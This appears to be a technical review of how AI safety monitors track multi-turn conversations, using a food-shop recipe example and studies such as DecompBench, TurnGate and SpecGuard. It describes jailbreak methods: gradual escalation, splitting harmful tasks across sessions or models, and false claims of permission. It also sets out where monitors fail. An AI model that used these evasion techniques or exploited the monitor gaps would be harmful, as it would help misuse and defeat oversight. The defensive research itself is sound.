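A guard handles excess text better when it alerts the developer. Google Cloud sets a limit of 65,536 tokens on several filters in Model Armor, its screening service for prompts and replies. If a longer text produces no match, the service reports that it skipped the check, rather than that it found nothing. An older version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for detecting jailbreaks and warned that longer text reduced accuracy without causing an error, so a developer would have had no sign that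 anything was wrong. With the newer behavior, the developer knows the check was skipped and must choose whether to fail open or fail closed.

A summary of earlier turns saves space but can lose details the monitor needs. "The customer asked several allergy questions" would be a fair summary of the food shop's conversation, but it would leave out the names of the ingredients. Without those names, the monitor can't tell that the next answer completes the recipe.

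The guard may also read a reply without the question. If the customer asks whether the sauce contains anchovy and the assistant replies "Yes, it does", the reply alone discloses nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks on Anthropic's earlier safeguards exploited this gap. They replaced the separate checks on prompts and replies with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the preceding conversation.

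Finally, a guard model can be given the full conversation but instructed to judge only part of it. The standard instructions for Llama Guard 4, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, let a developer include earlier turns but limit the verdict to the last message from the user or the assistant. When the guard judges a reply, it must also have the user's message, which Meta calls important context. In the food shop example, a guard with these instructions could be given all five ingredients and still correctly judge the last answer to be ordinary allergy information. The experiment in *TRACE* avoided this by instructing Llama Guard 3 to consider where the requests were heading.

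### Matching the guard to the model

The three network remedies have rough counterparts in chat systems. An operator could copy the normaliser by giving the model only the text that the guard has read. If the guard reads ten turns, the model would get the same ten, so earlier turns could not directly influence the reply. But the assistant would forget what the user said earlier, including any mention of an allergy. An operator could also imitate the IPv6 ban by rejecting any input that exceeds the guard's limit. That rule is simple, but it would turn away people with long documents or long conversations.

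The equivalent of copying the receiver's rule is to have the guard judge the same context that the model reads, including tool results and developer instructions. The guard and the model then receive the same text, but they may still process it differently. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests guards by placing a harmful cue at different points in a prompt and adding increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guards that generate their verdict one token at a time became much less accurate when the cue came early in a long text. The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, works differently and stayed close to its best score. The cue was always in each guard's input, so a log of that input would not show the failure.

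A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A guard that uses a probe does not need its own copy of the conversation, which could be shorter than the model's or formatted differently. A network monitor would have the same advantage if it could read the byte stream inside the receiving machine instead of rebuilding it from the packets.

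To use a probe, an operator needs access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have. Activations also differ from one model to another, so developers have to test the probe again, and perhaps retrain it, when they change the model. Monitors that imitate operating systems have the same problem when those systems are updated. The probe can also misinterpret the activations, even when the model has processed the text correctly.

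### No reference reading for language

Network engineers can find out which reading of a packet the receiver uses. Even where the specification leaves the behavior undefined, each operating system follows a rule, and researchers can send it test data and compare what comes back. Aubard and colleagues could list every way two pieces can overlap and test them all. The result may change with the next update or with the surrounding pieces, but a given machine produces one string of bytes from a given set of packets.

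Nobody can make such a list for the ways two sentences affect each other's meaning. A model's reply gives some evidence of how the model interpreted a request, which is one reason to judge the reply along with the request. But the reply doesn't prove what the user meant, since the food shop's assistant would give an allergic customer and a competitor the same answers.

Even experts who judge single prompts disagree about the correct answer. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews harmful prompts that its guard apparently missed on standard tests and concludes that most were harmless prompts with the wrong label. The developers were judging their own product, so they had a reason to prefer that explanation. Nothing equivalent to the returned bytes can settle the question, so someone has to interpret the prompt and the policy again.

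A network monitor should rebuild exactly what the receiver rebuilds, including the results of the receiver's odd rules, because an attack has to work on that machine. A conversation monitor also needs the same text as the model, but it should make its own judgment about whether the model should answer. If a user has persuaded the model that a harmful request is innocent, a monitor that judged the request the same way would let the answer through.

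## What a filter misses when it reads one message at a time

Giving a filter the whole conversation is worthwhile only if harm often depends on earlier messages. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing single requests with conversations, and by splitting harmful tasks into pieces to see whether models still refuse them and filters still flag them.

### Escalation within one conversation

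Two papers from 2024 drew attention to multi-turn *jailbreaks*, conversations that lead a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a group led by Nathaniel Li collected attacks people had written by hand. Researchers still use the collection. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), for example, tests a detector on 537 of these conversations.

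A long conversation gives a user more attempts, and its length alone might weaken a model's refusals. To separate these effects from those of gradual escalation, Li and colleagues, in their 2026 systematic review, put the same forbidden requests to four models in three ways. They asked once, repeated the request with small changes after each refusal, or started with a safe related topic and moved gradually towards the request. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

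| How the user asked | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, directly | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeatedly, with small changes | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| By gradual escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repetition added at most 6 percentage points, while escalation added 39 to 62. The two kinds of conversation were about the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

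A second experiment kept the number of turns fixed on seven models and changed only the sequence of questions leading up to the forbidden one. On every model, steadily escalating questions worked at least as well as mild questions throughout or questions in random order. On Llama 3, escalating questions succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for random order. On two of the weaker models, mild questions worked as well as escalating ones. All the models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

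These figures measure how often the model gave in, not how often a filter would have missed the attack. In the first experiment, the escalating conversation ended with the forbidden request itself, so a message filter might still have flagged that last message.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) tests small safety classifiers on only the final question and answer of each attack. The classifiers consistently performed poorly on multi-turn attacks, particularly decomposition, because the evidence was in the earlier exchanges. A classifier with 400 million parameters missed fewer harmful cases than one with 150 million for every type of attack, although the smaller one had the better overall score. A stronger classifier can therefore make up for some of the missing context, but the paper still describes the missing turns as a fundamental limitation.

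### Results for 2026 models

More recent tests give less uniform results. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single prompts with conversations of two to six turns on the same harmful goals. The conversations succeed more often, and their success rate rises with the number of turns. However, a different attack generator wrote the single prompts, so the gap between single prompts and conversations may partly reflect how the attacks were written.

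*ADVERSA* (2026) ran five attack conversations each against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, three of them in the first round. Only GPT-5.2 refused at first and then complied with a reworked request. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models, but they show that a success in a multi-turn test may have needed only one turn.

In *APort Vault* (2026), the attacker tries to get an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, to make a payment that the rules don't permit. At the test's three middle levels, the six listed categories of attack together produced 10 forbidden payments in 36,637 single-turn attempts and 130 in 34,913 multi-turn attempts, a rate about 14 times higher. But 112 of the 130 came from a single category, built on forged receipts. Without that category, the counts are 9 and 18, and the multi-turn rate is only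 about double the single-turn rate. The paper recommends reporting results by technique, since a few similar attacks can produce most of an overall difference.

An attacker can also learn from refusals without building up a conversation. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used an attacking model that rewrote its prompts based on the target's replies. The strongest version succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 harmful requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% against Claude Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

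Franco also tried six fixed disguises, one of which split the request into parts within a single prompt. Across all six, 0.17% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A request split within one message is the closest counterpart to a fragmented packet, because the model receives all the parts together and must join them before answering. The split therefore hides little from a model that can recognise the joined request.

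These percentages are not comparable enough to show a trend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies use different harmful requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. Some studies count a single harmful reply as a success, while others require the user to complete a harmful task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests in which a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user's goals and tactics, and another model plays that user. The tests on influence operations cover 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. In these, the simulated user reveals deceptive intent gradually, and even partial help counts as harmful.

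Anthropic's reviewers noticed two recurring problems in the test conversations. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. Spotting the second problem requires knowing what the earlier limit was. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results apply to the model rather than the whole service.

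### Turn, session and cross-session

Li and colleagues sorted 45 published multi-turn attack methods by how much a monitor has to observe to recognise them. Some can be recognised from the current turn alone. If a user pursues one fixed goal and keeps changing the wording, each attempt may be recognisable by itself, so a message filter can still be useful against a multi-turn attack.

Detecting gradual escalation usually requires seeing the whole session. A user can also go back and try several continuations of the same conversation, keeping whichever works best. Each version may look ordinary, so a monitor has to link them as branches of the same conversation. This requires a cross-session view, even though the user may never have opened a separate chat. Detecting a task split between separate sessions requires the same view. When an attack combines methods, the monitor needs the widest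 view that any of them requires.

There is less evidence for attacks split across sessions. Li and colleagues tested only attacks within a single conversation, because they found no implementations of the others suitable for controlled tests. They base their conclusion about split sessions on how the attacks work. Even a perfect reader of one session can't detect a harmful goal if nothing in that session points to it.

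Giving a filter more of the conversation doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The detector in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* did better with a short window of recent messages than with the full history.

### A definition of decomposition

Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack formally. Let *h* be a harmful goal and q₁, …, qₖ the requests into which the user splits it. The requests form a decomposition of *h* if

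q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The symbol ⊨ here means "is enough to achieve". All the requests together achieve the goal, and no single request does.

In the food shop example, *h* is obtaining the full recipe, and the requests are the five allergy questions. Only the five answers together give the complete list, so both conditions hold. Any four answers would also fall short here, but the definition doesn't require that, and a user could include requests that the goal doesn't need.

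The definition also doesn't require each request to be harmless. In Pramod and colleagues' own example, an agent drafts an e-mail meant to steal passwords long before it sends the stolen data to the attacker. The draft doesn't achieve the final goal, but a message filter could reasonably flag it. There is no good reason for a filter to block any of the requests only when each one is also permissible on its own, as the allergy questions are.

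To apply the definition, a monitor needs at least a rough description of *h*. The shop has written its recipe down, so its monitor can count the ingredients the assistant has confirmed. A company with a general-purpose assistant has no list of everything a user might be trying to put together. Pramod and colleagues call the full set of harmful goals unknowable in advance, so any written policy covers only part of it.

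### DecompBench

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured the effect of splitting harmful requests. They used DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that use tools such as databases, code repositories and messaging systems. Other researchers had split tasks that were written to be given whole. Kothamasu and colleagues object that the resulting pieces may still reveal the harmful purpose, or follow a sequence that no real attacker would use.

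The researchers began with 101 handwritten templates. Each is a graph whose points are steps and whose arrows show which steps need the results of others. They filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. A language model then described the goal of each completed graph as a request a person might make, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

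Every task had to meet four conditions:

- The whole task is harmful.
- It takes several steps that depend on one another.
- Each piece is harmless in isolation.
- The whole task is too difficult for a weak model that never refuses.

The last condition removes tasks for which an attacker would have no reason to trick a stronger model. To check it, the researchers gave the tasks to a small Llama model modified not to refuse requests. It refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none.

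GPT-4o split each task into three to nine requests, six on average. Three guard models then classified each request without the original task or the neighbouring requests, which is how a message filter would receive it. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the requests benign, Granite Guardian 4.1 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. On a sample of 150 requests, human labels matched the guards' in 95% to 99% of cases, so the guards were mostly right about the individual requests.

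The guards flagged roughly 3% of requests. With six requests per task, at most about a fifth of the tasks could have contained a flagged request, so blocking those requests would not have stopped many tasks.

Kothamasu and colleagues then gave the tasks to seven agents, once whole and once in pieces. For the split version, they sent the requests one at a time and cleared the conversation after each. Only the agent's changes to files, databases and other services carried over. A task counted as complete only if its outcome passed every check.

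| Measure | Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, whole task | 88.3% to 96.4% | 23.8% |
| Refused, split task | 5.5% to 16.6% | 1.8% |
| Completed, whole task | At most 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Completed, split task | 42.7% to 68.3% | 32.0% |

The fall in refusals is larger than it looks because the researchers counted a split task as refused if the agent declined any one piece. This gave an agent about six chances to refuse a split task but only one to refuse a task sent whole.

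Agent mistakes caused most of the failures on split tasks. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Such failures offer little lasting protection, since developers are trying to make their agents more reliable.

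The researchers cleared the conversation between requests, so the agent, like a message filter, had no access to the earlier ones. A monitor that stored one conversation couldn't have connected the requests either, because each conversation contained only one. DecompBench therefore tests the case where neither the model nor its monitor can connect the requests, and it doesn't measure how well a monitor would do if they all arrived in one conversation.

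The tasks are all in English and take place in a simulated workplace. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. Completion rates in a real company might be quite different, but the drop in refusals appeared for every agent and in all eight categories of harm.

### Combining models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argue in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that an attacker can split a harmful task between models. A user can give the difficult but harmless steps to a strong model that would refuse the whole task, and the openly harmful steps to a weaker model that refuses less. Testing each model separately would miss this danger. Kothamasu and colleagues cite the paper as one of two that showed decomposition attacks on language models are possible.

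Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an external testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The testers never obtained a complete working attack from the model alone. They reported 11 possible breaches of its safeguards, and Anthropic judged one to be ordinary repair work that its policy permits.

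In the other ten sessions, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests, each of which the policy also allows. They never gave Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Six of the ten produced no working attack. In the remaining four, the testers succeeded with help from a second, less capable model, which supplied the steps that turned the material into a weapon.

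Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without help from Fable 5.1. If so, the split requests gave the testers little they couldn't have gotten anyway. But Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the published account doesn't include a test of the weaker model by itself. Either way, the safeguards followed the policy on every split request, so a better classifier applying the same policy to one request at a time would also have let them through.

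### Cases outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent. The operators presented their work to the model as small, innocuous tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues cite the campaign as evidence that decomposition attacks already occur. They describe how the attackers divided a complex cyberattack into phases and subtasks and ran them over multiple interactions.

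In a later case involving many attackers, Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs that coding assistants had left on the computers of people using AI for crime or to search for software flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that these attackers got past the models' safeguards by splitting tasks across several sessions and by claiming ownership.

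Splitting was probably not the main method, though. Talos's own analysis, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), describes no sophisticated tricks. Most of the time the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. When one model refused, the user switched to another without restrictions. The logs also come only from attackers who left them behind, so we can't tell from them how common any method is among more careful attackers.

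Refusing a later message doesn't take back the answers a model has already given. In one of Biasini's examples, a model eventually resisted a user who was running attacks that flood websites with traffic, but by then the user already had the finished tools.

### Fragments and sub-requests

The comparison with networks works best for gradual escalation. The model needs the earlier turns, much as a receiver needs the rest of the stream, so a monitor can read them too, but it still has to judge them correctly.

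Decomposition is different, because the pieces don't depend on the service to join them.

| Question | Packet fragment | Sub-request in a decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is one piece useful alone? | No, the receiver needs the complete packet | Yes, each request gets a usable answer |
| Who joins the pieces? | The receiving machine | The user, possibly outside the service |
| How do the pieces fit together? | By position, under the receiver's rules | In whatever way serves the user's goal |
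| How does an observer know that the set is complete? | From the offsets and the flag on the last fragment | Only by knowing or guessing the goal |
| Do honest users send the same piece? | Seldom, if the split is abnormal | Often |
| What happens if one piece is blocked? | The receiver discards the rest | The user keeps the other answers |

The last row is important for defence. Dropping one fragment stops a packet, but if the food shop's assistant refuses the question about anchovy, the competitor still has four of the five ingredients and may find the fifth by tasting the sauce. The Trajectory Labs testers used a second model to get the pieces they were missing. To prevent the harm, a monitor has to block a piece that the user can't replace, and it may be unable to identify that piece.

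A filter that blocked individual sub-requests would also block legitimate users. A network can drop abnormally small fragments with little disruption, but people often have a good reason to send the same sub-request as an attacker, as with the allergy questions. Security staff, for example, ask for software repairs and explanations of known flaws every day.

A monitor also can't determine from the requests how many are still to come, or whether they belong to a larger plan. A network device can use the headers on two packet fragments to determine that they belong to a larger packet, but chatbot requests have no such headers, and most aren't part of anything larger. To detect a harmful task split across requests, a monitor has to identify a harmful goal that would explain them and then estimate whether that explanation is more likely than an innocent one.

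The pieces of a split request can also be combined in different places. In DecompBench, the results were combined in the databases and shared files that the agent was changing. A company that runs those systems could check the changes there, even if each request came from a fresh conversation. When a chatbot user combines the answers privately, there is no shared result to check.

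## How a conversation monitor keeps state and reaches a verdict

A conversation monitor needs a record of earlier turns and a method for reaching a verdict from that record. The record can be anything from the complete transcript to a single number, and information it leaves out can't affect the verdict.

### Three design choices

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three choices. Its *view* is the part of the conversation it reads, its *cadence* is the set of messages at which it makes a judgment, and its *scoring function* converts what it reads into a suspicion score. If C is the cadence, σₜ the score at message t and θ the operator's threshold, the first alarm comes at message

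t* = min{t ∈ C : σₜ ≥ θ}.

Monitors that read the same messages can still behave differently. Two of the designs Pramod and colleagues tested read the whole conversation so far. One checks after every message whether the tasks together point to harm. The other runs only when the assistant writes something, and it scores only the assistant's current action. In the food shop, the first monitor could raise an alarm at the customer's question about anchovy, while the second could do so only after the assistant replied. If the assistant declined to answer, the second monitor would have no disclosure to flag.

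The table compares six ways of keeping state.

| Design | What it reads at each judgment | What it keeps for the next one | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message so far | The transcript | A new verdict on the whole conversation |
| Running summary | The latest turn and the summary | The updated summary | A verdict on the summary |
| Ledger | The drafted reply and the ledger | A list of what the user has learned | Permission to send the reply, or a block |
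| Message vectors | Numerical summaries of recent messages | Those summaries | The probability of a jailbreak |
| Sequence rules | Facts extracted from the latest turn | How far each rule has progressed | The rule that matched and the turns responsible |
| Sequential test | Whether a warning signal fired | One number | An alarm, an all-clear or no decision yet |

### Rereading the full history

The simplest conversation monitor rereads the transcript from the beginning after each new message and gives a new verdict. It is the closest counterpart to Bro's method of searching a rebuilt stream from the start of the connection. The sequential monitor of Chen and colleagues (2025) works this way but reads only the user's requests.

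This design loses no text as long as the transcript fits in the context window. Its weak point is that the monitor may fail to connect messages even when it has all of them. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, measured how often this happens. They built a dataset called MTID with 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker produced the harmful dialogues by questioning commercial models and adapting its questions to their answers. The harmless dialogues use similar technical terms for legitimate purposes.

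Each harmful dialogue is labeled with the first turn at which the user would have enough information to carry out the harmful goal. A monitor misses the dialogue if it has not blocked a reply by that turn. GPT-5.2, given the full history and the drafted reply, missed 78.7% of the harmful dialogues in the test portion and blocked 17.4% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 99.8% of the harmful dialogues when given the same material and its standard instructions, which don't cover where a conversation is heading.

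### TurnGate

Shen and colleagues then trained their own monitor, TurnGate, to find the reply that completes a harmful capability. It also reads the full history, but it uses a different scoring function.

Let xₜ stand for everything in view at turn t: the delivered history, the user's new message and the drafted reply. Let Suff(xₜ, g) equal 1 if that information is enough for a capable person to achieve harmful goal g, and 0 otherwise. The turn to block is

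t* = min{t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1}.

This t* is the correct turn to block, whereas Pramod and colleagues use t* for the message at which a monitor first raises an alarm.

The definition depends on the assistant's replies as well as the user's questions. In the food shop, t* is the fifth turn if the assistant confirms anchovy. If the assistant offers only general allergy advice, the list stays incomplete and there is no turn to block. A monitor that reads only the questions can't tell these cases apart.

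When TurnGate is in use, the assistant drafts a reply and TurnGate passes or blocks it before the user sees it. A passed reply becomes part of the conversation history. If TurnGate blocks the reply, it substitutes a refusal and, in these experiments, ends the conversation.

TurnGate began as Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. Shen and colleagues first trained it on individual turns labelled "pass" or "block". They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for passing replies before t* and for blocking at t*, and penalising it for missing that turn, blocking too early or blocking a harmless dialogue.

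| Result on the MTID test portion | After labelled examples only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful dialogues blocked at the labelled turn | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| Harmful dialogues blocked earlier | 27.8% | 40.9% |
| Harmful dialogues missed | 37.9% | 17.7% |
| Harmless dialogues blocked | 16.0% | 16.6% |

Reinforcement learning cut misses by more than half, but most of that gain came from blocking earlier. TurnGate also blocked about one harmless dialogue in six. Shen and colleagues chose these dialogues to resemble the harmful ones, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

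TurnGate doesn't receive the goal g when it runs, so it has to infer it from the dialogue. It does this less well on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the harmful cybersecurity dialogues, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. An attacker that could adapt to TurnGate's blocks succeeded on 26% of the test goals under the lowest limit on attempts, and on just under 68% under the highest.

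### Running summaries

A running summary keeps the record short. After each turn, a model rewrites the summary to include anything new, and the monitor judges the summary instead of the transcript. The summary may omit details that matter later.

Shen and colleagues found little sign that summarising a dialogue helps a guard model by bringing scattered evidence together. They had Qwen3-4B summarise each MTID dialogue before a guard model judged it. Llama Guard 3 still missed 99.0% of harmful dialogues. Qwen3Guard missed 81.5%, slightly more than the 78.8% it missed when it read the dialogue itself. A stronger model might write more useful summaries.

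The summary can also be numerical. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measure how far a conversation has moved from its stated purpose. A text encoder converts the purpose into a vector e₀, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and converts a summary of the conversation at turn t into another vector eₜ. The drift is

S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ),

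which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Honest conversations also change subject, so Mishra and colleagues treat drift as a weak indicator. They combine it with a measure of how much the model has disclosed and with the trend in its refusals. They estimate that the refusal trend needs a full window of turns, six by default, before it can reveal a decline. Their test conversations have only eight user messages.

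Mishra and colleagues tested a weighted sum of the three signals on a test set with five kinds of attack. They report the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The sum reached only 0.523 with the default weights. Adjusting the weights raised this to 0.784, but the best combination gave 95% of the weight to the refusal trend and none to drift.

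A small neural network did better using the same signals and a few others. It carries 128 numbers from turn to turn, which are in effect a learned summary of the conversation so far. Mishra and colleagues trained it on synthetic conversations, and it scored 0.919 on a test set of 972 others, including 750 attacks by human testers.

A small version of Qwen3Guard that reread each transcript scored 0.997 on the same 972 conversations, but a larger version missed most of the harmful dialogues in MTID. Test sets differ greatly in difficulty. The harmful and harmless conversations in the set of 972 came from different collections, so differences in style may have helped the monitors separate them.

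*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes Recast, a system that uses a learned summary of the conversation to predict harm. Recast condenses the history into a fixed number of memory slots and compares the latest turn with both these slots and the recent turns. It then tracks how the result of this comparison has changed since the previous turn. It outputs the probability of harm on each future turn up to a limit, and the probability that no harm occurs within that limit.

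Lin and colleagues built a collection of 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, to train and test the system. Recast predicted 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. An early warning gives an operator time to act, but it comes before the conversation has produced anything harmful. The memory slots are also just numbers, so a reviewer can't read them to find out why the system predicted harm.

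### Ledgers

A ledger records what the user has already learned. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a very simple one, used in a privacy system for AI agents that send planning work to a cloud service. The system assigns a number of points to each kind of detail about an object. Before disclosing a new detail, it adds the detail's points to the object's total so far, and blocks the disclosure if the new total would exceed the object's limit. Repeating an old detail adds no points.

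The ledger would work well for the food shop. If each ingredient added 1 to the total and the limit were 4, the ledger would block the fifth ingredient, regardless of the order of the questions or how much unrelated talk came between them. Bro similarly counts the machines that an outside address has tried to contact.

A sum treats every fact as separate, but people can often work out one fact from others. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) presents a ledger that accounts for this, designed for mathematics tutors that should help learners without giving away homework answers.

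In one of their example problems, the learner calculates a bus fare at 7 cents per kilometre, after the bus has travelled for 3 hours at 54 km per hour and 2 hours at 41 km per hour. The solution has four steps, with results of 162 km, 82 km, 244 km and 1,708 cents. The system stores these steps as a graph of their dependencies. It also keeps three records for each learner: D, the results the tutor has revealed; M, the methods the tutor has demonstrated in worked solutions, such as multiplication; and S, the steps the learner has solved alone.

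Before the tutor sends a reply, the system adds the reply's content to D and M and works out which steps the learner could now complete. This is the smallest set C that satisfies

C = D ∪ {v : type(v) ∈ M and parents(v) ⊆ C}.

A step belongs to C if the tutor has revealed its result, or if the learner has seen its method and can obtain every earlier result it needs. The system withholds the reply if C contains the final answer or more than a set share (by default half) of the steps the learner has not yet solved.

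The tutor can therefore reveal the first two distances, which are two of the four steps, but not the total as well. The system also withholds a complete worked solution to the same problem with different numbers. That solution contains none of the four results, but it demonstrates multiplication and addition, which are all the learner needs.

Muttineni and colleagues tested the ledger on two small language models acting as tutors, with 60 problems for each. Without the ledger, a learner who asked for a worked solution with different numbers got the answer in 58% of attempts with one tutor and 100% with the other. The ledger reduced these rates to 8% and 18%, and simulated honest learners still finished 98% of the problems. When the learner asked for one step at a time, the ledger did no better than a version that kept no record between sessions. The problems were short enough for that version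 to catch most of these attempts.

The ledger fails when it doesn't match a reply to the stored problem it relates to. In this test it matched 82% of the renumbered problems to their originals, and with weaker matching more answers leaked. It also can't account for what a learner already knows. In a simulation with 3,000 longer problems, about a quarter of the learners who asked for single steps still got the answer, mainly because they could do some of the steps themselves.

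Most harmful goals, unlike mathematics problems, have no known list of steps. Mishra and colleagues try a more general ledger, which tracks the personal details a model reveals about each person or organisation. Its score gives sensitive details more weight and is multiplied by the square of the fraction of the profile revealed so far, so the last few details raise the score much more than the first few. For a profile with six entries, this factor is about 0.11 after two are revealed and 0.69 after five. In their tests, however, harmless questions about historical figures such as Marie Curie could score higher than harmful questions about invented private individuals.

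### Message vectors and a second network

The June 2026 model in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* uses two neural networks. The first reads each message separately and produces a vector that summarises it, plus vectors for the individual tokens. The second reads the message summaries in order, with labels for position and speaker, and can consult the token vectors for details. It outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak and raises an alarm if that probability reaches 50%.

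The model keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about twelve turns if a turn is a user message and its reply, and cuts each message to 256 tokens. Anything outside those limits has no effect on the verdict. The model also leaves out the assistant's final message, so the verdict covers the conversation up to the user's latest request.

The researchers trained the model on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, including 5,856 jailbreaks. It found 92.1% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, found 78.3%, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The new model had an advantage because it was trained on similar material. The researchers removed conversations that overlapped with the training data, but many of the harmless ones in both sets came from the same public collections.

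They also tested simpler versions of the second network.

| How the model combined the messages | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Message summaries in order, with access to token details | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Message summaries in order only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Token details only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| An average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Most of the gain in recall over a plain average comes from relating the messages to one another. Access to token details adds little recall but prevents almost half the false alarms, perhaps because a harmless lesson that gets steadily more specific can follow the same overall pattern as an attack.

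These results are for complete conversations, so they don't show how early the model would have flagged them. They may also provide little evidence of how well it detects decomposition attacks, which made up only 2,095 of the 48,339 jailbreaks in the training set.

### Rules over the sequence of turns

A neural network's verdict is hard to check. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses written rules to define which sequences of events count as a violation. The system first describes each turn by selecting from 15 simple statements, such as "the user pursues a harmful objective", "the user asks to continue" and "the reply contains procedural detail". Ten fixed rules then specify which combinations are forbidden, four within a single turn and six across two consecutive turns.

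One of the rules is

F(harmful objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ Q)).

F means "at some turn" and X means "at the next turn". Q means that the reply gives substantive help with specific detail and isn't an effective refusal. The rule matches if the user pursues a harmful objective in one turn, asks the model to continue in the next, and gets that kind of help.

SpecGuard turns each rule into a machine with two or three states. The machine for this rule starts in a searching state and moves to a waiting state when the user pursues a harmful objective. If the next turn contains both a request to continue and a detailed reply, the machine raises an alarm. Otherwise, it keeps waiting if that turn contains a harmful objective and returns to searching if it doesn't.

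The rules can apply only one turn ahead, so two of the 15 statements carry information from earlier turns. One of them records that an earlier turn established the objective the user is now referring to. SpecGuard can withhold a reply until it has checked the rules, and each alarm identifies the rule and turns that triggered it.

| Test set | Conversations | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall added by the two-turn rules |
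|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 1 percentage point |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 9 percentage points |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 11 percentage points |

Four stateless guard models, which judged each turn alone, reached a recall of between 6% and 63% on the same conversations. SpecGuard's memory explains only part of its lead over them. The last column shows that the single-turn rules already found most of the harmful conversations, although some of the statements those rules can use draw on earlier turns.

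Li and colleagues prove that the small machines apply the rules correctly. But the proof takes the 15 statements as given, and SpecGuard extracts those from the text with 52 pattern matchers and a further step that links related evidence. If a user phrases an objective in a way that no pattern covers, the machines apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts. A signature-based network monitor has the same weakness when an attacker renames a file. SpecGuard would also help little in the food shop case, because the customer never expresses a harmful objective.

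### Adding up weak evidence

Sometimes no single turn gives strong evidence of harm, but several together do. In their systematic review of multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues suggest that a monitor could update its risk estimate as turns arrive and flag the conversation for closer review once the evidence crosses a threshold.

The monitor then needs a rule for combining the evidence. Averaging is a poor choice because harmless turns lower the score. If one turn has a risk of 0.9 and nine others have a risk of 0, the average is only 0.09. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that finds averaging insufficient by construction.

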